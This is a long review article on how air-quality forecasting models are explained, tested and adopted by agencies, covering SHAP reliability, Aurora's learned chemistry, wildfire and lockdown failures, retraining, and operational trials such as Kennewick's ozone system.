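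### Good forecasts with the wrong reasons

Higgs and colleagues ran a different test, using three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a heated fluid. The solution circles one of two loops and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change determines which loop comes next. Because the equations are known, they could calculate how strongly each of the three variables affected the state a short time later. They compared these effects with the explanations of a network trained to make the same forecast, which it did with an R² of 0.9999.

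Researchers calculated separate reference answers for three types of explanation: gradients, methods with a built-in baseline, and methods such as SHAP whose baseline the user chooses. Effect sizes usually correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same type, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with references for other types. Two methods can therefore disagree about which input is most important without either being wrong.

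The explanations matched the physics best near the crossing, where forecast errors were larger, and least inside the loops, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors hardly grow inside a loop, so a network that has learned the wrong relationships can still forecast well there. Air pollution has similar settled spells, when even a persistence forecast does well, so low error during them is weak evidence that a model has learned the right relationships. A system of three equations is much simpler than a city's air, but an agency can check for the same pattern by looking at changeable days separately.

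Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*. They applied SHAP, LIME and other methods to models of a simulated electric arc furnace, whose true responses they knew. The better a model captured the process, the more correct its explanations were. The ocean test gave a similar result, with one of the four best methods averaging 0.8 on the accurate network but only 0.55 on a linear regression with an R² of 0.65. Both tests compared better and worse models, whereas Higgs and colleagues compared different conditions within one model. A more accurate model will usually have better explanations overall, but a good forecast on a particular day doesn't show that its explanation is correct.

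Reactions between gases make attributions harder to interpret. Suppose the rate of a reaction is the product of the amounts of two gases, each 1 on average, and both double. The rate rises from 1 to 4, and SHAP attributes 1.5 of the increase to each gas. If the two gases always rise and fall together, a model that squares the first and ignores the second fits the records equally well, and SHAP attributes all 3 to the first gas. This describes the model correctly but wrongly implies that the reaction needs only one of the gases. Hu and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Silva and Keller, say that attributions to inputs can't establish whether a network represents linked chemical processes, so they examined Aurora's internal workings.

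### Five explanations of ozone in eastern China

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attributions from real data with known atmospheric science in *Deciphering the impacts of meteorology on surface ozone variability in eastern China*. They trained five tree ensembles, including LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest, on daily peak ozone from 2013 to 2023 in three regions. The inputs were 14 weather variables, the day of the year and a running count of days, which stood in for slow changes such as those in emissions. The models' R² on held-back data was between 0.76 and 0.88. These scores probably overstate how accurate the models would be at forecasting, because Ye and colleagues chose the test data at random, so the training data can include the days just before and after a test day.

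The broad patterns made sense. Ozone rose with temperature and sunlight and fell with humidity and wind. Southerly winds raised it on the North China Plain, where they bring polluted air, and lowered it in the Pearl River Delta, where they bring clean air from the sea. None of the models had chemistry built in, so these patterns are decent evidence that the models had learned real relationships.

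The sizes of the effects were much less reliable. On the North China Plain in summer, the estimated effect of one extra degree ranged from 1.74 to 2.70 ppb of ozone, depending on the model. For a day 5 °C hotter than usual, that is a range of about 9 to 13.5 ppb. Hot days are usually sunny, and the models differed in how much ozone they attributed to heat and how much to sunlight. Ye and colleagues tried removing sunlight and three other inputs that vary with temperature, but the estimates still differed because temperature also follows the time of year. Removing the day of the year brought the estimates closer together but made all five models less accurate.

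Ye and colleagues also ranked LightGBM's inputs by SHAP, by permutation importance and by how much each input reduced the error during training, and the three rankings differed. They conclude that such rankings reliably separate influential inputs from unimportant ones but are not reliable for much else. An agency could say that heat contributed to an ozone forecast, but it should not publish a figure for heat's contribution based on one model.

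### Looking for faults

Attributions remain useful for finding faults, because staff can check what an attribution suggests before they act on it. *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) describes how researchers used them to help find a watermark that an image model could exploit in place of the picture's content. In an air-quality model, a large attribution to a station's identification number would be a similar clue, and staff should find out why the number matters.

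The same approach can help with numerical models. *Using an Interpretable Machine Learning Approach to Characterize Earth* reports on boosted trees trained to predict when NASA's GEOS model gets lightning wrong. Lightning matters for air quality because it produces nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. SHAP shows which conditions the trees use to predict an error. Developers can then test in GEOS itself whether those conditions cause the errors, so a misleading explanation would only waste some of their time.

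An explanation that shows no faults is not strong evidence that a model has none. Sullivan cites researchers who built models whose SHAP and LIME explanations hid the most important input. Both methods run the model on artificial combinations of inputs, so a developer can design it to detect those combinations and apply a harmless rule to them, while using the hidden input on real cases. An agency that buys a model should therefore compare the model's forecasts on real days that differ mainly in a suspect input, rather than rely on the supplier's SHAP charts.

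When several attribution methods agree, that is some evidence that they describe the model correctly. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that agreement counts only if each method is consistent across related cases, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. The methods also need to differ enough in how they calculate attributions. In the test by Higgs and colleagues, one method's results correlated at 0.95 with those of two others, but the three are nearly the same calculation on that type of network. Every sound method would rank PM10 first for model B in the earlier example. Their agreement would be good evidence about model B, but it wouldn't show that PM10 matters more than PM2.5 in the air.

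### When a short reason is good enough

Rudin objects that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. Sullivan replies that science relies on useful falsehoods. For example, the ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but the law still explains why a balloon expands as it rises. The assumption works at low pressure, where interactions make almost no difference, and fails at high pressure. On this view, an explanation may leave out or distort anything that doesn't affect the result.

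Sullivan concludes that SHAP and LIME are both at risk of failing that standard. One test Sullivan proposes is to remove the inputs that an explanation marks as irrelevant and see whether the model still reaches the same decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test.

A forecast office could run a version of this test every morning. Suppose a model forecasts 45 µg/m³, the alert level is 40, and staff want to explain the warning by saying that particle levels are already high and the wind is light. They keep today's pollution reading and wind and run the model 50 times, each time taking all the other inputs from a different past day with similar readings and wind. If the forecast stays above 40 in 46 runs, the explanation is enough to account for the warning. If it drops below 40 in half of them, something else mattered, perhaps a layer of warm air trapping pollution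 near the ground, and the public statement should mention it. Taking all the other inputs from the same day keeps their combination realistic.

A reason that passes can go into a public forecast as a statement about the model, such as "the forecast is high mainly because particle levels are already high and the wind is light". A forecaster who has looked at the weather maps can add that light winds let pollution build up. That is a claim about the air, and it rests on meteorological evidence, which SHAP can't replace.

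### Blaming a source

Sullivan adds that a simplification suited to one purpose may fail at another. Someone explaining a model's decision can leave out how the inputs depend on each other if the model leaves it out too, but someone advising a person on what to change can't, because the advice has to work in the real world.

Suppose the city sprays its roads to settle dust, and PM10 falls from 120 to 90. If staff enter the new value and leave PM2.5 at 80, model A still forecasts 80, model B forecasts 60 and model C forecasts 70. The true effect depends on how much of the road dust is fine enough to count as PM2.5, and staff can't learn that from records in which PM10 and PM2.5 always moved together.

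In many forecasting models, the most important input is something no one can change. Band and Mohammadi found that recent PM2.5 readings dominated the SHAP ranking for their Taiwan network, and they warn against treating the shares as direct causal effects. Schuster and Boge think SHAP can sometimes suggest possible causes, which researchers then have to confirm by other means.

Ozone in the Pearl River Delta rose between 2013 and 2019. Three of the five models that Ye and colleagues trained attributed about 46 per cent of the rise to the running count of days, which stood in for emissions and other slow changes, while the other two attributed about 28 per cent to it. A government that used these shares to judge how far its clean-air policies had affected ozone would get very different answers depending on the model.

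Utah has funded a tool that comes closer to assigning blame. Reddy, Wells and Holloway (2026), in *Using Satellite Data and Interpretable Machine Learning for Ozone Source Apportionment*, trained a random forest on nine inputs, including satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide and of formaldehyde, a sign of organic vapours. They used SHAP to divide ozone among groups of sources and compared the result with a chemical transport model that tracks ozone back to emissions. On days when ozone exceeded the standard at two Salt Lake City sites, the figures in ppb were:

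| Group | Transport model | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | 16.6 | 14.0 |
| Plants and soil | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Heat | none | 5.5 |
| Ventilation | none | 5.1 |
| Smoke | none | 0.7 |
| Background | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Predicted ozone | 66.8 | 73.1 |

Reddy and colleagues consider this good agreement, and call the tool an inexpensive complement to conventional modelling that is good enough for states' official clean-air plans. The two columns are similar where they can be compared, even though they cover different years and the transport model's human sources include the whole state. But heat and poor ventilation raise ozone by helping emissions already in the air to form it or by keeping it from dispersing, and the transport model counts the resulting ozone under the sources of those emissions. SHAP instead attributes 10.6 ppb to weather. If all of that came from human emissions, SHAP's figure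 for human sources would be 24.6 ppb, well above the transport model's 16.6.

The smoke estimates are easier to check. On 7 August 2021 a narrow plume crossed south-western Utah, and ozone was 25 ppb higher than the average of the day before and the day after. SHAP attributed 18 ppb to smoke. That is a reasonable match for a single event, though the weather may also have changed over those three days.

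Neither column shows how much ozone would fall, or in some places rise, if Utah cut traffic. To estimate that, the state would have to run the transport model again with lower emissions. Numerical models can also attribute pollution to the wrong source. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing, assumed nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

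## Whether past accuracy holds when conditions change

A model's past accuracy shows how well it forecasts days like those it was tested on. The days an agency most needs to forecast are often different because of a wildfire, a lockdown that has emptied the roads or unusual weather. A model that contains the right chemistry and pollutant transport should handle such days better than one that has only learned patterns, so researchers have begun to test learned models under unfamiliar conditions.

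### Adding nitrogen oxides to Aurora's forecasts

Microsoft's Aurora contains no chemical equations. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues published experiments testing whether its air-pollution version had learned ozone chemistry from the CAMS data used to train it.

They started with the ozone cycle of the two nitrogen oxides, nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). In steady daylight, the splitting of nitrogen dioxide by sunlight and the destruction of ozone by nitric oxide roughly balance:

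J × [NO₂] = k × [NO] × [O₃]

J is the rate at which sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, k is a constant, and the brackets stand for concentrations. Any forecast of the three gases therefore implies a strength of sunlight. Suppose two neighbouring cells both have 40 ppb of ozone. One has 2 ppb of nitric oxide and 8 ppb of nitrogen dioxide, so J is k × 10. The other has 4 ppb of each, so J is k × 40, which implies sunlight four times stronger than in the first cell. The balance fails at night and near fresh exhaust, so it is only a rough check.

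Hu and colleagues calculated J for a forecast 12 hours ahead on 1 September 2022. The CAMS forecast gave a smooth map. Aurora's map was noisy and showed the outlines of the patches into which the network divides the globe. It also had large blank areas where Aurora forecast a concentration of zero or less for at least one of the gases.

They then added nitrogen oxides to Aurora's starting data, in every cell and at every altitude, and compared the new forecasts with the unaltered ones for starting times from June 2022 to May 2023. With 5 ppb added, median surface ozone was 6.1 ppb lower after 12 hours, and ozone fell in 89 per cent of surface cells. The direction is right and the size is plausible. One molecule of nitric oxide removes one of ozone, so 5 ppb of nitric oxide can directly remove up to 5 ppb of ozone, and slower night-time reactions with nitrogen dioxide can remove more.

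But some of the ozone forecasts were negative. In real air, the reaction that consumes ozone slows as ozone runs out and stops at zero, because its rate depends on how much ozone is left. Aurora doesn't enforce that limit. Negative values are easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues point out that impossible combinations of positive values are much harder to notice.

Adding only 0.5 ppb raised Aurora's predicted ozone in parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. This is plausible because vapours from tropical plants let extra nitrogen oxides produce ozone. But Aurora receives no data on those vapours, so it may have learned only that ozone behaves differently in those places. If so, its predictions would become unreliable if conditions there changed.

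After 72 hours, median ozone in the 5 ppb experiment was 0.5 ppb above the unaltered forecast. Extra nitrogen oxides can go on to form ozone, so this increase too could be a chemical effect. Aurora may instead associate high nitrogen oxides with a strong local source and forecast as if the source were still there. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The clearest failure came in a smaller experiment, in which Hu and colleagues added 100 ppb of nitrogen oxides in the single column of cells nearest Beijing. Within 12 hours Aurora's nitrogen dioxide forecast had changed across East Asia and India, and by 72 hours the changes had reached the Middle East. India is more than 2,000 km from Beijing, so the wind would have had to blow at about 170 km/h to carry the gas there in 12 hours, and most nitrogen dioxide stays near its source.

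### Smoke that fades within a day

Hu and colleagues also picked the three wildfires with the strongest carbon monoxide signal in the CAMS data for the period, in Spain, Alaska and central Russia. Carbon monoxide is a common marker for smoke. The Spanish fires began in Galicia on 14 July 2022 and burned about 25,600 hectares. In the CAMS forecast that started the next day, carbon monoxide stayed high near the fires and a plume moved north over 48 hours. Aurora started from the same data, which already included the smoke, but by 24 hours its plume had largely faded towards background levels. Results were similar for the other two fires.

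This is probably because Aurora receives no information about fires after the forecast begins. CAMS keeps adding smoke during the forecast, while Aurora has only the smoke that was in the air at the start and smooths it out. For an agency, this is a worse fault than a small average error because the people under the plume are the ones who need a warning.

Harder and colleagues compared forecasts from AIFS-COMPO, another neural network that receives no emissions data, with ground-based readings of aerosol optical depth. The readings peaked strongly over North America during the wildfire season in the summer of 2024. The network's five-day forecast reproduced the peak, while the numerical model's five-day forecast showed a clearly weaker one. This result comes from a single season, and optical depth is not a street-level measure, but it shows that smoke does not fade in every neural network's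 forecasts.

*Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale* (Kheder, Boy and Liu, 2026) goes further by including fires directly as an input to its model, Foehn, which forecasts daily PM2.5 up to seven days ahead. Foehn releases 32 virtual particles in each cell and follows them backwards through the forecast wind, using the equations of an established transport model, to find where the air came from and which fires and cities it passed over. A neural network then uses this information to produce several alternative maps.

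Foehn was tested on two fires that started on 12 July 2022 in the Gironde, in south-western France. The forecast issued on 11 July, before the fires started, gave almost no chance of smoke on 18 July, and no system could have done better. The forecast issued on 13 July gave 94 per cent of the area that exceeded 25 µg/m³ at least a one-in-four chance of doing so. But the zone it marked as likely to exceed that level was five times too large. If an agency had warned everyone in that zone, roughly four-fifths of the warned area would have had cleaner air than the warning implied.

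Foehn can't yet run in real time at full detail because its starting maps are estimates that researchers produce later. Its results also show that physical inputs help only when they are accurate. Adding emissions from human activity made its average forecast about 4 per cent worse across most of Africa, where the emissions inventory misses much of the charcoal and fuelwood that people burn and leaves out desert dust.

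### Opening up the network with sparse autoencoders

Faults such as the fading plumes appear in the output. To find out how Aurora produces its forecasts, Hu and colleagues examined its internal calculations. At each layer, Aurora describes every patch of the map with a list of between 512 and 2,048 numbers. A single number means little, because the network uses it for many purposes at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

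x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers, b is a constant list, each d is a pattern called a feature, and each h is the strength of that feature in this patch. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. If only a few features are active in any one place, a person may be able to see what each one responds to.

Hu and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of 48 layers, each with a dictionary eight times as long as its input list, giving 475,136 features in all. The features reproduced more than 99 per cent of the variation in the first and last stages of the network but only about 78 per cent in the middle, so they do not capture part of what Aurora does there. Some features were active over plume-like regions and others followed the boundary between day and night. One was active almost entirely along a single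 line of latitude, a pattern that corresponds to nothing in the atmosphere.

Researchers tested whether a feature affects the forecast by removing its contribution everywhere and letting Aurora finish the calculation. Removing feature 2712 changed forecast surface ozone by 0.84 ppb on average after 12 hours. In single cells, ozone rose by as much as 24 ppb and fell by as much as 16 ppb. Nitrogen dioxide changed by 0.063 ppb on average and by up to 57 ppb in one cell. Removing feature 2866 changed ozone by almost as much as removing feature 2712.

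This is stronger evidence than a map of which features are active, because removing the feature changed the forecast. But its meaning was unclear. Removing it altered several pollutants at once, with sharp contrasts between land and sea and alternating rises and falls over the oceans that resembled wind patterns more than chemistry. The researchers knew they had removed something important but couldn't identify it, unlike a modeller who switches off deposition in a numerical model.

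Hu and colleagues found a possible reason in a broader analysis of Aurora's internal patterns. The main patterns followed weather and geography, with the Andes and the Tibetan Plateau clearly visible, and few seemed specific to chemistry. Aurora learned weather first and pollution later, and the later training may have changed too little of the network, though the researchers could not confirm this.

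### The limits of the Aurora experiments

These experiments compared Aurora's forecasts with CAMS, which is also a model. Where Aurora's plume faded and the CAMS plume did not, this comparison alone can't show which was closer to the real smoke, although the CAMS version is more believable because fires were still burning. Aurora was also trained on CAMS data, so agreement between the two would have been weak evidence that Aurora was right.

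In the nitrogen oxide experiments, Hu and colleagues compared Aurora only with itself and did not add the same gases to a numerical model. Negative ozone is chemically impossible, but nobody knows whether 6.1 ppb lower or 0.5 ppb higher is correct. Raising nitrogen oxides by 5 ppb over every ocean and in the stratosphere is also unrealistic, so a strange response there doesn't show how Aurora would handle a city that cuts its traffic by a third. An agency could learn more by making a realistic change in one region in both a machine-learning model and a numerical model and comparing the results.

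The experiments also don't measure forecast errors at monitors, and a model with confused internals can still forecast well in ordinary weeks. Hu and colleagues argue that skill on past data can't establish that a model will stay reliable as emissions, fires and the climate shift, and that agencies should also judge a model by its internal mechanisms. Their results support the first claim better than the second, since they could not yet predict from Aurora's internals when it would fail.

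### Numerical models near fires

Numerical models include the chemistry that Aurora lacks, but they also fail near fires. *Evaluation of the Unified Forecast System Air Quality Model (UFS-AQM)* covers NOAA's current system in the 2020 fire season, when a record 10.1 million acres burned in the United States. From 13 to 20 September, smoke and cloud over the Pacific Northwest were so thick that satellites could not detect the fires below. The model's smoke input was therefore too low, and it badly underestimated PM2.5.

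The Quebec fires of June 2023 showed how large such errors can be. *Development of the next-generation air quality prediction system* (Huang, Stajner and colleagues, 2025) compares NOAA's previous system with the one that replaced it in May 2024. For 28 June, the old system forecast less than 35 µg/m³ around the Great Lakes, while the highest readings were above 250. The new system's forecast was much closer to the readings.

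The researchers could explain the gain. The old system used fire data that were a day late and constant through the day, and its map stopped near the Canadian border, so smoke from Quebec had to enter through its edges. The new one covers Canada and uses hourly fire data. This supports the claim that developers can trace and repair faults in a numerical model. The new system still assumes that each fire will burn for the next 72 hours as it did in the last 24, so it will miss any sudden growth.

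However, the upgrade that Li and colleagues tested on the summer of 2023 improved ozone forecasts but made PM2.5 forecasts worse. In June, the original version's PM2.5 forecasts were 24 per cent too low on average and the upgraded version's were 36 per cent too low, mainly because the upgrade made fine particles settle much faster over forests. The slower settling had probably made up for part of the missing smoke. In August, when both versions captured the fires better, the upgrade raised the hit rate and lowered false alarms at high concentrations. A numerical model can also be accurate because its errors cancel out, and it can lose that accuracy when conditions change.

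The two evaluations disagree about one episode. Huang and colleagues found that the new system matched the late-June peak of about 68 µg/m³ averaged over the eastern states. Li and colleagues found that the same version missed the 27 to 30 June peak in the national average. The two studies averaged over different areas, and Li and colleagues suspected that their fire-emission settings were too low. An agency should check which settings its own forecasts use before relying on either result.

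### What the 2020 lockdowns did to forecasts

Smoke can raise pollution above a model's forecast, and a lockdown can lower it below. Ji, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Urban Air Quality Shifts in China*, studied seven cities during the COVID-19 lockdowns, between 23 January and 7 April 2020, when nitrogen dioxide fell by 42 per cent in Beijing and 36 per cent in Wuhan compared with a year earlier. They fitted an additive model to weather and pollution data from before the lockdown, then adjusted it using data from the lockdown.

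In Wuhan, the original model had an RMSE of 21.9 µg/m³ for nitrogen dioxide, and the adjusted model had 9.0. Averaged over the cities, adjustment cut the RMSE by 44 per cent for nitrogen dioxide and 30 per cent for PM10. This was an additive model, so the result shows that readability does not protect a model from outdated data. Its curves would have shown a reader the effects of wind, temperature and the day of the week, but not that the traffic behind the weekday term had gone.

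The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Ji and colleagues tested on only three consecutive days and trained on the rest of the lockdown. An agency would not have had most of that data in the first weeks, when its forecasts were least accurate.

*Deep Learning Approach for Assessing Air Quality During COVID-19 Lockdown in Quito* reports networks that predicted ozone before the lockdown with an R² of 0.86, nitrogen dioxide with 0.58 and PM2.5 with 0.43. The researchers then estimated the lockdown's effect by comparing actual readings with the networks' predictions of Quito's air without a lockdown. That comparison also includes the networks' own error, which could be a large part of the difference for PM2.5. A forecaster whose forecasts are suddenly too high has the same difficulty telling a faulty model from a real change in emissions.

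### How quickly a model goes out of date

Supporters of choosing models by forecast skill answer that agencies should check forecasts continuously and retrain when errors grow. There is little evidence on how fast errors grow, and most of it concerns weather. *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic* (2025) trained a simple model, which predicts from the last observation, on weather over Western Europe in the 1950s. Its error on 2020–2024 was 0.09 per cent higher than that of the same model trained on the 2000s. Basic weather relationships change slowly, so the parts of a pollution model that deal with wind may stay valid for years, while the parts that stand in for emissions can become wrong in a week.

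Another weather experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Balancing Computational Efficiency and Forecast Error in Machine Learning-based Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) retrained models every hour for three American cities. The lowest error on validation data for Miami's cloud cover changed by up to 60 per cent within 100 hours, which the researchers took as a sign that models need rapid retraining. But a freshly retrained model can also have a higher error because the clouds have become harder to predict, and retraining can't fix that.

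*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that few studies have asked when to retrain a model, and that a detected change in the data does not necessarily mean retraining will help. Its method uses recent forecast errors to learn when performance is about to get worse.

Retraining can also take effect too late. Suppose a city's nitrogen dioxide forecasts become 15 µg/m³ too high on the first day of a lockdown, and the agency corrects them each day by the average error of the past 120 days. After 14 days the correction is 15 × 14/120, or less than 2 µg/m³. After 76 days, the length of the Chinese lockdown period, it would be 9.5 µg/m³. If traffic then returned at once, the forecasts would be 9.5 µg/m³ too low. A 14-day window would adjust within two weeks, but it would also react to every spell of unusual weather and contain almost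 no high-pollution days.

A learned model can go out of date even when atmospheric conditions have not changed. AIFS-COMPO needed retraining to match ECMWF's current numerical system, so an agency that uses such a model has to check its accuracy again whenever the supplier upgrades the numerical system.

### What five exceedances can show

Continuous checking works well for detecting changes that affect every day. If daily errors normally scatter by about 10 µg/m³ and are independent, their average over four days is uncertain by 10/√4, or 5 µg/m³, so a lockdown that shifts every error by 15 µg/m³ would stand out within the first week.

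Critics reply that this doesn't work for rare episodes. Suppose a city has five exceedances in a year and its model predicted four of them, a hit rate of 80 per cent. The chance of catching at least four out of five depends on the model's long-run hit rate h:

chance = 5 × h⁴ × (1 − h) + h⁵

| Long-run hit rate | Chance of catching at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 74% |
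| 90% | 92% |

In a year with five exceedances, a model that misses half of them in the long run would still catch four or more about one time in five. If a model catches four of the five, the standard 95 per cent range for its long-run detection rate runs from 28 to 99.5 per cent. If the true rate were below 28 per cent, four or more hits would happen less than one time in 40, and if it were above 99.5 per cent, a miss would be equally unlikely. Even catching all five would leave the lower limit at 48 per cent.

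To narrow the range to about 10 points either side of 80 per cent, the agency would need n exceedances, where:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.10

This gives n = 61, which would take about 12 years to collect at five cases a year. A city's emissions and monitors change over that time, so the early cases describe different conditions from those the agency now has to forecast. The number needed is probably higher, because five smoky days from one fire are closer to one test than to five.

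Pooling readings from many places helps, but less than one might expect from the number of readings, because few of them are extreme. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* collected about 650,000 hourly readings from 79 Californian stations around 1,375 fires between 2013 and 2025. Only 1,832 readings (0.28 per cent) were above 225.5 µg/m³, the study's threshold for hazardous air, an average of 23 hours per station in almost 13 years.

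The researchers tested each model on fires left out of its training and scored the warnings with F1, which counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

At the hazardous level, a small network trained on the fire data scored 0.63 and persistence scored 0.49. Four large general-purpose forecasting networks, which had not been trained on these fires, scored between 0.47 and 0.54. One of these, Chronos-2, had a mean absolute error close to the others' but an RMSE of 23.4 µg/m³, against 12.6 for the small network, because it occasionally made very large errors. In a plot of one severe fire, the models increasingly underestimated the sharpest peaks at 24 hours ahead.

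Even this careful design may overstate the accuracy of the trained networks. One station's readings were often assigned to several fires burning at the same time, so 650,000 readings became 1.7 million records. If one of those fires was in the training data and another in the test data, a network trained on some of the same hours it later had to forecast. The study describes no step to keep such fires in the same set.

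The experiments on Aurora suggest that agencies could partly make up for the shortage of cases without waiting for a fire. An agency could add a smoke plume to a model's starting data in hundreds of weather situations and check whether the smoke moves downwind and persists for as long as the fire burns. If the plume vanished within a day, the agency would have found a fault before the fire season began. This test couldn't produce a hit rate, because there would be no monitor readings of the invented smoke to compare with the forecasts.

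## What agencies need before they put a model into use

It is useful to test whether a model carries a hypothetical smoke plume downwind correctly, but an agency needs more than this before it relies on the model to warn the public. Someone has to approve the model, run it alongside the current system and plan for failures. The agency also has legal duties, which differ between countries.

### What has decided adoption so far

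Moran and colleagues report that Canada's environment ministry requires a new forecasting system to improve overall performance, or at least not reduce it, even if its developers believe its science is better. An internal management committee decides twice, first after tests on several past periods and again after the new system has run beside the old one for at least two months. The criterion doesn't cover whether staff can explain a forecast.

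Before the ministry launched its new numerical air-quality model on 11 June 2024, the developers tested each of the model's eleven changes separately. They judged five to have a high impact, five a medium impact and one a low impact. The new model then ran in parallel for almost four months, from 13 February to 10 June.

NOAA gives weight to the judgement of the people who use its forecasts. According to its *AQ Workshop 2023 Summary*, NOAA planned to introduce the current national model in early 2024, "pending favorable assessment of performance by AQ forecasters" in state and local agencies. The model went into service that spring.

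NOAA still relies on numerical models. Yang's 2026 list of systems in operation contains the regional air-quality model, a global particle model, smoke and dust models, a dispersion model and a forecast of ozone in the stratosphere. According to Yang, a computer upgrade has delayed the next version of the regional model to fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Machine learning appears to be further from operational use. The agenda for NOAA's January 2026 forecasters' workshop lists a 15-minute talk on a machine-learning project, DAFCOM (Dynamic Forecasting of Air Composition), in the session on laboratory research, separate from the updates on NOAA's main prediction systems.

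Some state agencies have moved faster. By June 2023, Idaho's Department of Environmental Quality was on the third version of its own system, according to its *IDEQ Air Quality Machine Learning Forecast System* (2023). The system combines several machine-learning models to forecast three days ahead, twice a day, for 59 ozone monitors and 161 PM2.5 monitors, most of them outside Idaho. It uses AirNow readings, a NASA numerical forecast and 32 weather forecasts from the University of Washington. Staff receive the results by email and as spreadsheets for each regional office.

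These records suggest that accuracy, forecasters' approval and computing capacity have mattered more than explanation. But the Canadian and NOAA decisions concerned numerical models, whose developers can often trace an error to its cause, so the committees had little reason to ask for an explanation. They might ask for one before replacing such a model with a neural network.

### The stages of an operational trial

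Agencies use different names for the steps, but a full trial has six parts:

1. **Past data.** Developers run the model on periods that they kept out of training, using only information that a forecaster would have had at the time.
2. **Parallel run.** The model produces real forecasts every day beside the current system, while the public still sees only the current one.
3. **Forecaster review.** The people who issue warnings compare the two on days they remember and report where the new model misled them.
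4. **Experimental release.** The agency publishes the forecasts with a label saying that nobody should rely on them yet. AIFS-COMPO is at this stage.
5. **Full use.** The model supplies the official forecast, and staff keep scoring it.
6. **Fallback.** The agency keeps an older system ready and decides in advance who can switch back to it, and when.

The parallel run finds faults that a test on past data can't, such as late weather files, monitors that change their format and forecasts that arrive after the deadline. But it is a poor test of rare events. Suppose a city has five exceedances a year, each equally likely to fall in any month. The chance that a two-month run contains none of them is (10/12)⁵, or 40 per cent. For a four-month run it is (8/12)⁵, or 13 per cent. Real exceedances cluster in seasons, so a spring run could easily miss both winter haze and late-summer smoke. This is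 why Canada's committee looks at several past periods before it allows the parallel run.

Forecaster review needs a fixed procedure, or it may capture only the complaints of whoever speaks up. NOAA's workshop set aside most of an afternoon for evaluations of NOAA's ozone and PM2.5 forecasts by 12 state, local and regional bodies, including Connecticut's agency. A separate talk covered errors in ozone forecasts under different smoke conditions in the mid-Atlantic states. None of the talk titles mentions explaining a model, though forecasters may have raised it in the 100-minute general discussion. The reviewers have a direct stake in the forecasts because, according to NOAA in 2024, they publish forecasts through AirNow and send alerts through local weather offices.

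Agencies can easily neglect fallback systems because they cost money every day and are rarely used. Canada runs its forecasts on one of two identical supercomputers in separate halls and can move them to the other. This protects against a broken machine but not a bad model. To be able to replace a bad model, an agency needs to keep the previous one running and receiving data. If a neural network corrects a numerical forecast, the uncorrected forecast can serve as the fallback, though the agency should check whether it is good enough to publish alone.

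### An ozone forecast for Kennewick, Washington

Washington State University runs AIRPACT, a chemical transport model for the Pacific Northwest. In 2017 and 2018, not counting days with wildfire smoke, the monitor at Kennewick, in the hot, dry south of Washington State, recorded ten days when ozone was unhealthy for sensitive groups, and AIRPACT missed all of them. *Development of a Machine Learning Approach for Local-Scale Ozone Forecasting* (Fan, Dhammapala and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that the university and the state's Department of Ecology built in response.

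The system has two parts. In the first, a random forest predicts the day's air-quality category, and a linear regression uses that category, yesterday's ozone and the weather forecast to predict the ozone concentration. The developers gave the rare bad days extra weight so that the forest would still predict them. The second part uses two random forests, the second of which is trained on the cases where the first was wrong by more than 5 ppb. The system uses the first part when predicted ozone is above 70 ppb and the second part otherwise.

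On held-back data from 2017 to 2020, the first part caught five of the ten unhealthy days. The second caught none, although it had the lowest average error of the three models. The first part's score on the critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, was 0.28. With five hits and five misses, that implies about eight false alarms:

5 / (5 + 5 + 8) = 0.28

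About five of every 13 warnings would have been right. That may be acceptable for a text message to people with asthma, but it would be hard to justify closing building sites on that basis.

The system has issued public forecasts three days ahead since May 2019. It uses 27 weather forecasts, retrains every day and offers email alerts. It did no better than AIRPACT in 2019 or 2020, but Kennewick had no unhealthy ozone days in those years, so two seasons of live running did not test whether the system could predict them, which was the reason for building it. They did show that it could run every day, taking minutes on one processor. AIRPACT needs 120 processors for three hours, but it covers Washington, Oregon and Idaho, while the new system then covered one monitor. Fan and colleagues report that they have since extended it to ozone and PM2.5 at other monitors in the region.

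The developers had also removed four smoke days from the data as too rare to predict. WSU's *ML model description*, written for the public, explains in a few plain sentences that the tool learns how weather relates to measured ozone and applies that relationship to several weather forecasts. A resident deciding whether to trust the tool in August would also need to know that the smoke days were removed.

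### Correcting Europe's forecasts at the monitors

The European forecast from the Copernicus service, CAMS, is the median of several chemical transport models, whose developers upgrade them once or twice a year. A correction trained on last year's errors may therefore not suit this year's model. Bertrand, Meleux and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the European air quality forecast of the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service*, compared two ways of handling this, using 2019 forecasts at up to 1,535 stations, depending on the pollutant.

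The local method trains a separate model for each station on at least a year of that station's records, or at least a summer of them for ozone. The global method trains one model for all of Europe on only the last three days of data, and trains a new one each morning. Three days at 1,000 stations give 3,000 examples, enough to cover many kinds of weather. To keep some local detail, the researchers subtracted each station's average recent error from the numerical forecast before training. They repeated this for every day of 2019 to simulate a working forecast service.

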